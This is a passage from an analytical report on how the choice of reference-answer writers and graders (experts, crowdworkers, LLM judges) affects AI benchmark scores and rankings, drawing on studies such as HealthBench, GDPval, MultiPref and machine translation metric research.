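The size of the penalty can therefore determine the ranking, and choosing it is a judgment about style. Very short answers do seem to lose content. In MDIA's results on 525 examples, answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000.

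### Help from a language model

If writers draft with a language model, the model's choice of points and wording can end up in the reference answer. That model and others with similar training are then likely to score higher. Adding writers may not correct this bias, because twelve people who edit drafts from the same model will probably write more alike than twelve who work alone.

Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft the Japanese criteria. Specialists accepted its proposal for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4%. The drafts mostly added conditions, so criteria with substantive changes became longer. Decisions to split criteria, remove them or change their weights depended on the physicians.

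Reviewers who did not know where each criterion came from found something to correct in 5.0% of the accepted drafts, compared with 14.1% of the plain translations that specialists had kept. The adaptation also did not clearly favor models related to the drafting model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol gained 7.7 points, while the two Claude models gained 7.1 and 7.8. All the leading commercial models may still share a tendency towards added conditions. Only a comparison with rubrics that physicians wrote unaided could rule this out, so evaluators who allow model drafting should have writers produce rubrics without it for a random sample of the questions.

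### What translation researchers found

Researchers in machine translation studied these problems first, because their automatic metrics compare a system's output with a human translation. BLEU, long the most common metric, counts the word sequences that the two share. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, give 13 good Czech translations of one headline. The same system's output scores anywhere from 10 to 100, depending on which translation is the reference.

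*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) tested how the type of reference affects system rankings, using 22 English-to-German systems and 1,997 test sentences from a 2019 competition. Ten linguists wrote a second reference translation, and other linguists paraphrased both translations as freely as they could. Human translators often follow the sentence structure of the original, and paraphrasing removes much of this "translationese".

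The table's last column gives the agreement between BLEU's ranking of the systems and the human raters' ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

| Reference | Accuracy according to raters (0–100) | Agreement with human ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
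| Paraphrase of the second | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better of the two translations for each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Both translations at once | – | 0.75 |

The differences in τ look small, but they matter among the best systems. Human raters put Facebook's system first. Scoring against the original reference placed it sixth of the top seven, while scoring against the paraphrase placed it first. The original reference favoured literal translations. It most often matched Facebook's output on stock phrases, such as the German for "he said", whereas the paraphrase mostly matched it on names and facts. Adding more sentences from the same translators would have favoured the same systems, because the style would have been the same.

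The table also shows that a lower-rated answer can be a better reference. Raters considered the paraphrases less accurate than the translations, but using the paraphrases as references produced better rankings of the systems.

*Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023) describes another example, a Czech project in which two translation scholars revised each text until neither could improve it. Raters scored the result above three translations from an agency. But when Zouhar and Bojar used each of the four as a reference, the metrics agreed best with human judgments of individual sentences for one of the agency's translations. Its average τ was 0.154, compared with 0.147 for the scholars' version, which had often restructured the sentences.

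Here the freer reference did slightly worse, whereas in the German study it did better. Machine assistance may be part of the reason, because one of the agency's translations was largely edited machine output. The two Czech papers seem to disagree about which translation this was, but it was probably the one that worked best as a reference, since its wording was closest to that of the competing systems.

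Using several references per sentence can help. Averaging scores over all four Czech references raised τ to 0.166, and in a larger pool that included edited versions, agreement improved as references were added, up to about seven. But two of the agency's translations together also reached 0.166. In the German study, using both translations was no better than using the second alone, which Freitag and colleagues attribute to the translations' shared style. An additional reference therefore seems most useful when it differs from the others in a relevant way.

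Zouhar and Bojar also cite a 2013 study of older systems, in which 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each were about as useful as 3,000 sentences with one. Averaging alone cannot explain the gain, since 200 sentences with seven references each have only 1,400 references. The extra references probably also let BLEU match correct wordings that a single reference would have missed. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that additional references also improved BLEU's agreement with human preferences on general instructions, although language models wrote those references.

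The Czech project also compared people with different training. Four professional translators, three translation students and four people without translation training rated 160 passages in each of the four versions and corrected the errors they found. The professionals' ratings averaged 5.0 out of 6, the students' 5.3 and the untrained group's 5.8. The untrained group also overlooked the most errors.

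Zouhar and Bojar then used the corrected versions as references. For the weakest translation, the professionals' corrections raised τ by 0.025, the students' by 0.009 and the lay people's by 0.019. For the best agency translation, the gains were 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011 respectively. With so few passages and people, these differences could easily be noise, so they do not show that professionals' corrections made better references, even though professionals noticed more errors.

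### Learning the writer instead of the task

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) asked whether a model could score well by learning the habits of the people who wrote a data set. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on three data sets that crowdworkers had written. In the smallest, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them.

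When the team told the model who had written each question, its accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The model was also less accurate on questions by unfamiliar writers. To test this, the team held out the questions of five different groups of five minor contributors, one group at a time. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on these questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

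To check whether unfamiliar writers' questions were just harder, the team took each of the five most productive writers in turn and moved 10% to 30% of their questions from the test set to the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on two of the three data sets, so difficulty was not the main cause there. Accuracy hardly changed on the third, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples.

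These results are dated, because evaluators now rarely train a large model on part of an expert-written set before testing it on the rest, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with expert rubrics. But developers do sometimes train on such sets. *Rubricon* randomly split 1,704 HealthBench prompts into 1,204 for training and 500 for testing. The automatically generated rubrics used in training drew on physicians' replies, and physicians' criteria determined the test scores. Some of the same physicians may have written material for both sets, so part of the trained model's 20.5% improvement could come from learning their habits. The comparison with a rival method is more reliable because both methods used the same split.

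Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test questions. The same rule would make sense for companies that hire experts to write both training data and evaluations.

### Who wrote HealthBench

HealthBench's 262 physicians come from 60 countries and cover 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that they "have practiced in 60 countries", a weaker claim because one doctor can practise in several. Neither figure shows how many physicians each country contributed. If each physician represents one country and one specialty, this unusually broad panel still covers at most 262 of the 1,560 possible combinations.

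Language models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians listed. Physicians then wrote a rubric for each conversation. Each rubric criterion has a positive or negative weight, and an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that several physicians validated and that apply to many conversations, but they make up only a small part of most rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, and 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. The score therefore depends mainly on what each rubric's writers considered important.

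Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in whether they judged a consensus criterion to be met. That figure measures how leniently physicians apply existing criteria, so it does not show that they would write similar ones.

### Why physicians score poorly on physicians' rubrics

Physicians also wrote replies to the HealthBench conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than those replies. *Rubricon* does not treat the physicians' replies as ideal answers because they do not score highly under the benchmark's expert rubrics.

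One possible explanation is that the physicians wrote poor answers. They were not treating a real patient, and a brief reply can leave out a warning the patient needs. The other explanation is that the rubrics mostly measure how many relevant points an answer covers, which is not what physicians aim for when they write.

The evidence seems to favour the second explanation. In the Japanese version of HealthBench, 43% of the criteria concern completeness, 29% accuracy and 7% communication. Completeness criteria account for most of the severe penalties, so an answer can lose many points without containing a false statement. MDIA's answers scored worst when they were under 2,000 characters, and if HealthBench's physicians wrote as briefly as the WHBench experts, their replies were far shorter than that.

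The Decoder also reports that doctors improved the answers of older models in tests from September 2024. This suggests they recognised what a good answer needed, even if they did not include all of it when writing from scratch.

Faults in the rubrics may also have lowered the scores. Hisada and colleagues attribute over a third of the problems they corrected to the original HealthBench. Some criteria penalised correct first-aid advice. In one case, one criterion gave 7 points for stopping a medication and another deducted 10 for it. But such faults affect models too, so they cannot easily explain why models score higher.

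To help settle the question, evaluators could count how many points the physicians lost through omissions and how many through wrong or unsafe advice. They could also ask physicians to answer again, with instructions to cover everything a patient might need. If the scores rose sharply, that would mean the original low scores mostly reflected brevity. Until someone does this, a model's lead over physicians on HealthBench is good evidence that it covers more of the listed points, but much weaker evidence that it gives better medical advice. Covering more points may still help a patient who cannot ask a follow-up question.

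### Choosing the writers

Whether varied backgrounds or deep expertise matters more in a group of writers depends on whom the conclusion is about. Fifteen cardiologists from one hospital may write better cardiology questions than fifteen doctors from different countries, but they will share that hospital's habits. For a general conclusion, writers on the same topic should come from different institutions or traditions. Evaluators should also record each writer's specialty, country and place of training, so that they can check whether a system's score depends on these factors.

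Another choice is whether to commission several reference answers per question. Let w be the share of the score variance that comes from who wrote the reference answer. With r independent answers for each of n questions, and scores averaged over them,

variance of the mean score = σ² × (1 − w + w/r) / n.

Suppose w is 0.3 and the budget covers 120 reference answers. Collecting two answers for each of 60 questions gives 70% more variance than collecting one for each of 120 questions. For precision alone, more questions are therefore better than more answers per question, as long as new questions are cheap compared with reference answers and enough different people write the answers.

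With only one answer per question, evaluators cannot tell how much the experts disagree. A reasonable compromise is to choose 20 of the 120 questions at random and have a second expert answer them without seeing the first answers.

If a question has several reference answers, evaluators must also decide how to combine the scores. The average measures agreement with a typical expert, while the highest score measures agreement with at least one. When two guidelines are equally acceptable, using the highest score is fairer because a system that follows either one gets full credit. But it also gives full credit to a system that agrees with the only expert who is wrong.

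Rubrics need more coordination, because criteria from different people can contradict each other. For *HealthBench Professional*, physicians worked in groups of three or more and revised each rubric together. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divided the work among 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals. Seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence, two settled disputes, and two defined the scope and principles. Each criterion that makes a medical claim has at least one traceable source.

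Hisada and colleagues had one specialist revise each case and two other physicians review it. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. But people who review a draft tend to accept it, so this figure does not show that the reviewers would have written the same criteria themselves.

On matters of fact, pooling the views of a large panel can obscure a correct answer. If only one physician in five knows about a new guideline on high blood pressure, a majority vote would penalise a system that follows it. The German translation study also gives some support to choosing between answers instead of pooling them. Taking the better translation for each sentence gave a τ of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for using both.

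The objection is weaker for matters of judgment, such as how much detail a patient needs or whether a warning deserves five points or nine. Experts can reasonably disagree about these, and an average of their views is better than one person's preference. Evaluators can therefore let the most relevant specialist settle factual criteria, citing a source for each, and have the whole panel set the weights. If the panel disagrees strongly about a weight, the evaluators should recalculate the scores with the highest and lowest values proposed and see whether the ranking changes.

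## How a grader's expertise changes the verdict

Even when everyone accepts the reference answers, graders may disagree about whether a model's answer matches them. How much this matters depends on whether experts agree with one another, whether non-experts would rank the systems differently, and whether an LLM judge grades more like an expert or a non-expert. Each of these needs its own evidence, because experts can disagree about many individual answers and still produce the same ranking as non-experts.

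### How often experts agree

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation, with grades grouped by essay, was 0.58, so differences between the essays did not explain 42% of the variance in individual grades. On a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. With that many graders, such a gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so two graders would typically differ by about 2 points.

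For preferences and right-or-wrong verdicts, most papers report raw agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. This figure can look good for the wrong reason. Two graders who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept the same pass rate but chose which answers to pass at random. In the earlier example, the experts passed 84 of system A's 120 answers, the judge passed 91, and they agreed on 103, or 85.8%. Chance agreement is 0.700 × 0.758 + 0.300 × 0.242, or 60.3%. κ is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance, which is 0.255/0.397, or 0.64.

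Researchers often call a κ in this range "substantial", but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that nobody has established universal thresholds. James recommends a confidence interval for every agreement figure. κ can also be low despite high raw agreement if one verdict is very common, so it is best to publish the raw agreement and the counts alongside κ.

Agreement also depends on which systems the graders compare. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ScholarQA-CS2, the successor to the computer science part of ScholarQABench. An LLM judge gives each report four scores, one for how many of the necessary points it covers, one for how many of its paragraphs are relevant, and two for how well its citations support its claims. The overall score is the average of the four.

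The team hired five graders through the freelance platform Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four were computer scientists and one was a mathematician. For each of 200 randomly assigned questions, two graders ranked reports from three systems, which gave 600 pairwise comparisons. Graders could rank reports as tied.

The graders agreed on 55.0% of comparisons, if a tie from one grader and a winner from the other counts as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues say that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. But even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%, so they probably gave these cases full credit. If so, the graders picked opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons, which is much less worrying than the overall disagreement rate of 45%.

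In comparisons between the two best systems, the experts agreed with one another 55.3% of the time and with the judge 43.4% of the time. When a strong system was compared with a weak one, they agreed with one another 73.1% of the time and with the judge 83.7% of the time. The same graders look far more reliable when the choice is easy, so agreement rates from studies of different systems are not comparable.

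The last pair of figures also shows that a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If each expert independently gives the majority verdict 82% of the time and there are no ties, two experts agree on 71% of comparisons, but a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with each expert on 82%.

### Professionals as graders: GDPval

The 71% in that example is the actual agreement between professionals in *GDPval*. OpenAI's full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. Other professionals from the same occupation graded the results for a smaller set of 220 tasks, five per occupation. They were given the request and the source files, and ranked at least two unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison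 took over an hour on average.

Each model did every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the expert's work, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of them. The interval around that figure would be ±2.2 points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and ±6.6 if the nine comparisons for each task always had the same result. The actual interval is somewhere between, so the result may be compatible with parity. Win rates for single occupations are very imprecise because each occupation has only five tasks.

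The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes named itself and graders may have recognised other models by their style. The graders also judged presentation as well as correctness. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and following instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Prompting GPT-5 to check its formatting and making some changes to the software around it raised its win rate by about 5 points. Someone who only needs correct figures might therefore reasonably choose a model with a lower win rate.

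OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals on 66% of comparisons, while professionals agreed with each other on 71%. Under the simple model above, an expert gives the majority verdict 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%, so the gap widens from 5 points to about 7. OpenAI does not consider the automated grader a full substitute for professional graders.

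The models in that paper are now far behind the frontier, and newer results are hard to compare with its findings. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Claude Fable 5 on GDPval-AA v2, a variant of the benchmark. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, according to EconoTimes (October 2026).

OpenAI still uses GDPval for economic research. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) links larger gains on the benchmark to faster growth in business use of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 for GPT-5.6 across 19 kinds of department. With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.69, so this is weak evidence that professionals' verdicts predict what businesses find useful.

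### Experts and crowdworkers

GDPval has no non-expert graders for comparison. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used MultiPref, a data set in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons. To avoid breaking ties within a group, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too.

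On 23.6% of these, the experts' verdict differed from the crowd's, and on 9.2% the two groups named opposite winners. Jha found a similar pattern in 246 MT-Bench comparisons, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5%. Yet the two groups of graders on each data set ranked the six models in the same order.

Not all of that 9.2% comes from expertise. If experts and crowdworkers judged in the same way, and every grader picked the better answer 80% of the time, two graders would agree on 68% of comparisons. Two pairs of graders that were each unanimous would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time by chance. A fairer test would check whether experts agree with each other more often than with crowdworkers.

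The models' win rates give better evidence of a real difference. Switching from experts to the crowd changed them by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement would produce shifts of only about 1 point. Some of the shift therefore seems systematic.

Jha used these shifts to estimate how likely models are to swap places in a ranking. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models 4 points apart swap about 6% of the time, and two models 2.2 points apart swap about 20% of the time. Six models spaced 4 points apart have five neighbouring pairs, and the chance of at least one swap is 28%. Ten models spread evenly over the same range are about 2.2 points apart and have nine neighbouring pairs, which raises the chance to 86%. For twenty models, it is over 99.9%.

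The 0.28 chance of a change in ranking is too low for the actual six models, because they were not evenly spaced. One pair was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance that the ranking changes is at least 38%. Using all the real gaps in the same calculation gives roughly 60%. Jha supports the lower figure by resampling the comparisons, which also gave 28%, but that method starts from the shifts that actually occurred, so it estimates something different. The correction strengthens Jha's main argument, that identical rankings of six models are weak evidence about a longer leaderboard.

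Many of these swaps would hardly matter, though, because they mostly involve models within two or three points of each other. A model that leads the next one by more than about 4.3 points has at most a 5% chance of falling behind it.

On a small reference set, the choice of questions usually affects the result more than the choice of graders. System A's lead over B had a standard error of 4.7 points on 120 questions. If switching graders added a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the total would be 5.4. With 1,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions would fall to 1.6 points, and the graders would become the larger source of uncertainty. However, the MultiPref results come from a general collection of prompts. The effect of switching graders could be much larger in a specialist field where laypeople cannot recognise a dangerous error.

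### Which graders an LLM judge resembles

Jha also gave 2,500 of the comparisons to three open-weight LLM judges. All three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) |

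These figures leave out comparisons on which a judge changed its verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed. Including them shrinks the differences to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three intervals then reach zero.

One explanation is that developers train models on crowdworkers' preferences, though Jha could not check the training data. Another is that the experts' verdicts are noisier, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. Jha rejects this second explanation because noise would produce the largest difference for the most consistent judge, and the table shows the reverse. But the three intervals overlap so much that their order could easily be due to chance.

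Technical choices had larger effects than the choice of human graders. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed a model judge's verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only the output format, from a structured record to a single digit, one judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts on 47.2% of 500 items. Finding out which people a judge resembles therefore requires running it in both orders and keeping the format fixed.

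Hwang and colleagues compared two depths of expertise. In their "near-expert" setting, four computer scientists each chose five existing questions in or near their field. In the "deep-expert" setting, these four and one other grader each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, and graded the reports on their own questions. Each question had three reports, which gave 60 comparisons in the first setting and 75 in the second.

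The judge's overall score matched the near-experts' preferences in 65.0% of comparisons and the deep experts' in 57.3%. On relevance, where graders marked paragraphs that did not address the question, the judge agreed less with near-experts (43.3%) than with deep experts (54.7%). Hwang and colleagues conclude that depth of expertise has a significant effect and that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert.

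The groups are too small to support this. The table gives 95% intervals for the change from near to deep experts. The last column uses a guessed intraclass correlation of 0.3 among the three comparisons for each question.

| Agreement with judge | Near-expert | Deep-expert | Change if all comparisons are independent | Change if grouped by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 39 of 60 | 43 of 75 | −7.7 points (−24.1 to 8.8) | −7.7 (−29.1 to 13.8) |
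| Relevance | 26 of 60 | 41 of 75 | +11.3 (−5.5 to 28.2) | +11.3 (−10.6 to 33.3) |

All four intervals include zero, and the results are compatible with a large effect in either direction. The paper compares the two settings on ten such measures, and none of the changes is significant even under the more generous assumption. Detecting a true change of 7.7 points with 80% power would take about 630 independent comparisons in each setting, and detecting one of 11.3 points would take about 300.

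Even a significant change would be hard to interpret. The deep experts had different questions, which they had written themselves, so they knew exactly what they had wanted to find out. There was also one more grader, and the team had to replace Elicit, one of the systems, with Falcon. The graders and the judge had regularly disagreed about Elicit's reports, so removing them should have raised agreement. That cannot explain the fall in overall agreement, but it might explain the rise in agreement on relevance.

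The choice of judge model mattered about as much as familiarity with the topic. When Hwang and colleagues reran the 200-question study with other judge models, agreement between the judges' relevance scores and the experts' overall preferences ranged from 24.3% for one Claude model to 40.5% for GPT-5.1.

In a follow-up, the graders reconsidered 151 passages on which they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, using the judge's reasoning when it was available. In both settings, they insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's view, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

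This is the strongest evidence for an effect of expertise (p = 0.004). But the 151 passages came from only 20 reports, and an intraclass correlation of about 0.15 within reports would be enough to make the result non-significant. It is plausible that people defer more readily on topics they know less well, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

There is better evidence that the judge is lenient. Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing checked whether sources fully supported 80 claims and agreed with the judge on 69% of them. In 85% of the disagreements, or about 21 of 25, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Agreement rose to 75% without Elicit's claims, which the researchers often found confusing.

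### Picking the better answer or filling in a rubric

The same expert may also give a different verdict depending on what the evaluators ask. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 30 tasks from commercial legal practice and 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience.

For each task, the team prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. Each lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. About 17 lawyers used each method on every task.

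In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. That answer scored higher on the rubric in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. The difference is 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6). Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment, versus 4.7 for rubric scoring.

Pooling the lawyers' judgments made the difference between pairwise comparisons and rubrics look much larger. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for pairwise comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. If 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of picking the better answer, their majority is correct about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance.

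However, the better answers were usually also longer. Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of the resulting pairs. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' preference beyond chance. Removing that share would lower the pairwise result from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the result for rubrics. This may be too large an adjustment, because a longer legal answer can be better because it covers more exceptions, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. Still, a preference for longer answers could explain most of the advantage of pairwise comparison.

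In about three quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, answers of different quality received the same number of points under the rubrics. The rubrics may have been poor at detecting the differences that the prompts created, such as depth of analysis and willingness to take a position. A rubric written around those qualities might have done better.

The lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues in 66.2% of pairwise judgments. GDPval's 71% measures agreement between individuals, so the two figures aren't comparable. If every lawyer independently preferred the better answer 66.9% of the time, each would match a reliable majority about 67% of the time, but two lawyers would agree with each other on only about 56% of comparisons.

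More experienced lawyers did not benefit more from pairwise comparison. If anything, its advantage over rubrics was smallest among the most senior. This gives little support to the suggestion by Yang and colleagues that comparisons might capture tacit expertise that is hard to write down in a rubric. All eight LLM graders they tested also did better with pairs than with rubrics.

Nagl argues that rubrics should still be the default where someone may challenge the result, as in an exam, because others can check the standard and how the grader applied it. If a lawyer only says which of two memos is better, others have no such record to check.

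Hwang and colleagues also found that experts' agreement with the judge depended heavily on the question they were asked. Near-experts' overall preferences matched the judge's coverage scores in 25.0% of comparisons. When the same people rated how well the same reports covered the topic, agreement rose to 58.3%. Among deep experts, it rose from 25.3% to 60.0%. These increases are about three times as large as any difference the team found between near and deep experts, and are unlikely to be due to chance. An expert's overall preference is therefore a poor check on whether a judge measures coverage correctly.

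### Matching the graders to the purpose

If the score is meant to measure specialist correctness, the graders need to know the particular topic. In the Czech study, untrained people missed the most translation errors, and a patient is unlikely to notice that a plausible dose is wrong. Evaluators can have each expert sort the questions into those within, near and outside their field, as Hwang and colleagues did, and assign only those within it where possible. They should record how often graders skip a question, because the answers that remain may be easier to judge.

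Whether writers should grade answers to their own questions is harder to decide. Asai and colleagues didn't allow it. Writers know best what a complete answer requires, but they may mark down a correct answer that differs from the one they had in mind. It is safer to have a second specialist in the same topic grade the answers, with the writer available to explain the question.

If the score is meant to measure usefulness to ordinary readers, the graders should resemble those readers, not be specialists. Specialists may not notice an unexplained term and may dislike background that a newcomer needs. For a literature tool, suitable graders might be doctoral students from neighbouring fields.

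Many systems need both experts and users as graders. For a hospital chatbot, pharmacists could check the doses and warnings against a rubric, while patients say which of two answers makes it clearer what to do next. Evaluators should publish the two results separately, because a high clarity score could hide dangerous errors in an average. They should also compare an LLM judge with each group separately, since agreement with patients is no evidence that it can replace the pharmacists.

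## How many graders, and how many questions each

The number of graders to recruit and the number of questions to give each one depend on whether evaluators want to draw conclusions about those particular graders or about graders like them.

### Fixed and random graders

Graders are a fixed factor if the conclusion concerns only the people who did the grading. A hospital might treat its three senior pharmacists this way, because their judgment is the standard the system has to meet. Graders are a random factor if they stand for a larger population, such as pharmacists in general. A repeat of the evaluation would then use different people, so the interval has to allow for variation between graders.

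Graders can differ in leniency and in which systems they prefer. If every grader scores all the systems, leniency cancels out of the comparison, because a lenient grader raises every system's score. Differences in preference, which statisticians call the system-by-grader interaction, do not cancel out, so they limit how well a few graders can rank systems.

In an extreme example, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026, *Two Emojis of Difference*) asked eight language models to express the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated every model's emojis for 290 Bangla sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. This fully crossed design, in which every grader rated every system on every sentence, produced 6,960 ratings.

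An F test checks whether the systems differ by dividing the variation between their average scores by the variation that chance would produce. If the graders are treated as fixed, the chance variation is the residual, which is the variation left over after accounting for systems, sentences and graders. If the graders are treated as random, it is the system-by-grader interaction, because three people's tastes would make the averages differ even if the wider population liked all the systems equally.

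| | Graders fixed | Graders random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between systems (mean square) | 11.85 | 11.85 |
| Variation expected by chance (mean square) | 0.64 | 20.25 |
| F | 18.62 | 0.59 |
| p-value | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.76 |
| Pairs of systems that differ significantly | 19 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Approximate gap needed for significance | 0.08 points | 0.46 points |

The best and worst systems were only 0.34 points apart. All three graders favoured the same system in 5 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the 7 or so expected by chance.

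The winner also depended on which graders were on the panel. Gemma-3-27B came first with all three graders, but removing one of them put Claude 3 Haiku first, and removing another put Mistral Large first. Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last. Much of this variation came from some graders' preference for more emojis. Each extra emoji raised one grader's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and had no clear effect on the third's.

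Both analyses are valid. These three people gave some systems higher ratings than others, and they would probably do so again on new sentences. But their ratings provide almost no evidence about which system other Bangla speakers would prefer. The p-value of 0.76 also doesn't show that the systems are equally good, because a test with three graders has little power.

A grader's leniency matters when someone reads a score on its own. The three graders' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. If the graders are a sample from a larger population of graders, the 95% interval for that population's average rating runs from 1.6 to beyond the top of the five-point scale.

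Small panels cause the same problem in other tasks. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, used real ratings of how coherent and repetitive summaries were to simulate studies in which all systems were equally good. When three people judged all 100 documents, standard tests at the 5% level found a significant difference about 40% of the time. Of the 95 published studies of summaries they surveyed, 58 did not report the total number of annotators, so readers could not judge this risk.

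### The generalisability coefficient

Generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, divides the variation in scores into variance components, one for each source. Evaluators can use the components to predict how reliable a different number of graders or questions would be. For a ranking of systems with m graders who all score the same n questions, the generalisability coefficient is

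G = S / (S + P/m + Q/n + E/(mn)).

- S is the variance between the systems' true average scores, which the evaluation is trying to measure.
- P is the variance from graders' preferences for particular systems. Only more graders reduce its effect.
- Q is the variance from systems doing better on some questions than on others. Only more questions reduce its effect.
- E is the remaining variance, including a grader's inconsistency from one answer to the next. More graders and more questions both reduce its effect.

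G runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the systems' scores in two evaluations with different graders and questions. A conventional target is 0.8. The formula omits grader leniency because it doesn't affect a ranking. Comparing a score with a pass mark requires a related measure, the dependability coefficient, which also counts leniency and question difficulty as error.

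If the graders are fixed, P/m counts as part of the signal instead of the error, so G rises. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated data in which three language models grade learners' writing. G is 0.93 if the three models are treated as a sample of possible models, and 0.98 if the conclusion is only about those three.

In the emoji study, G was 0.336. P was about 0.068, so with three graders P/m was 0.023, about twice the 0.012 that Sadab and Sakhawat seem to have used for S. With three graders, G could not exceed 0.012/(0.012 + 0.023), or about 0.35, even with infinitely many sentences. They calculate that with the same 290 sentences, G would reach 0.8 with 27 graders and 0.9 with 70.

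The figure of 27 is probably too low, because 0.012 is the variance of the eight observed averages, which includes noise. If the systems were equally good, the graders' tastes alone would typically produce a variance of about 0.02. The standard estimate of S subtracts this noise and comes out negative. Analysts usually set negative estimates to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does, which makes G zero for any number of graders. The number of graders needed could be anywhere from about eight to more than anyone could recruit, according to a 95% interval calculated from the mean squares. Three graders are therefore too few to rank these systems or to show how many graders would be enough.

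LLM judges face the same limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated that a single judge scoring answers from 0 to 5 could not raise G above 0.60 on MT-Bench, however many questions it graded. With only the six current-generation judges, the limit was 0.80. In a separate test, asking judges to choose between two answers raised the limit to 0.99, because they disagreed much less about which system was better. However, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

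### Does this apply to experts grading factual answers?

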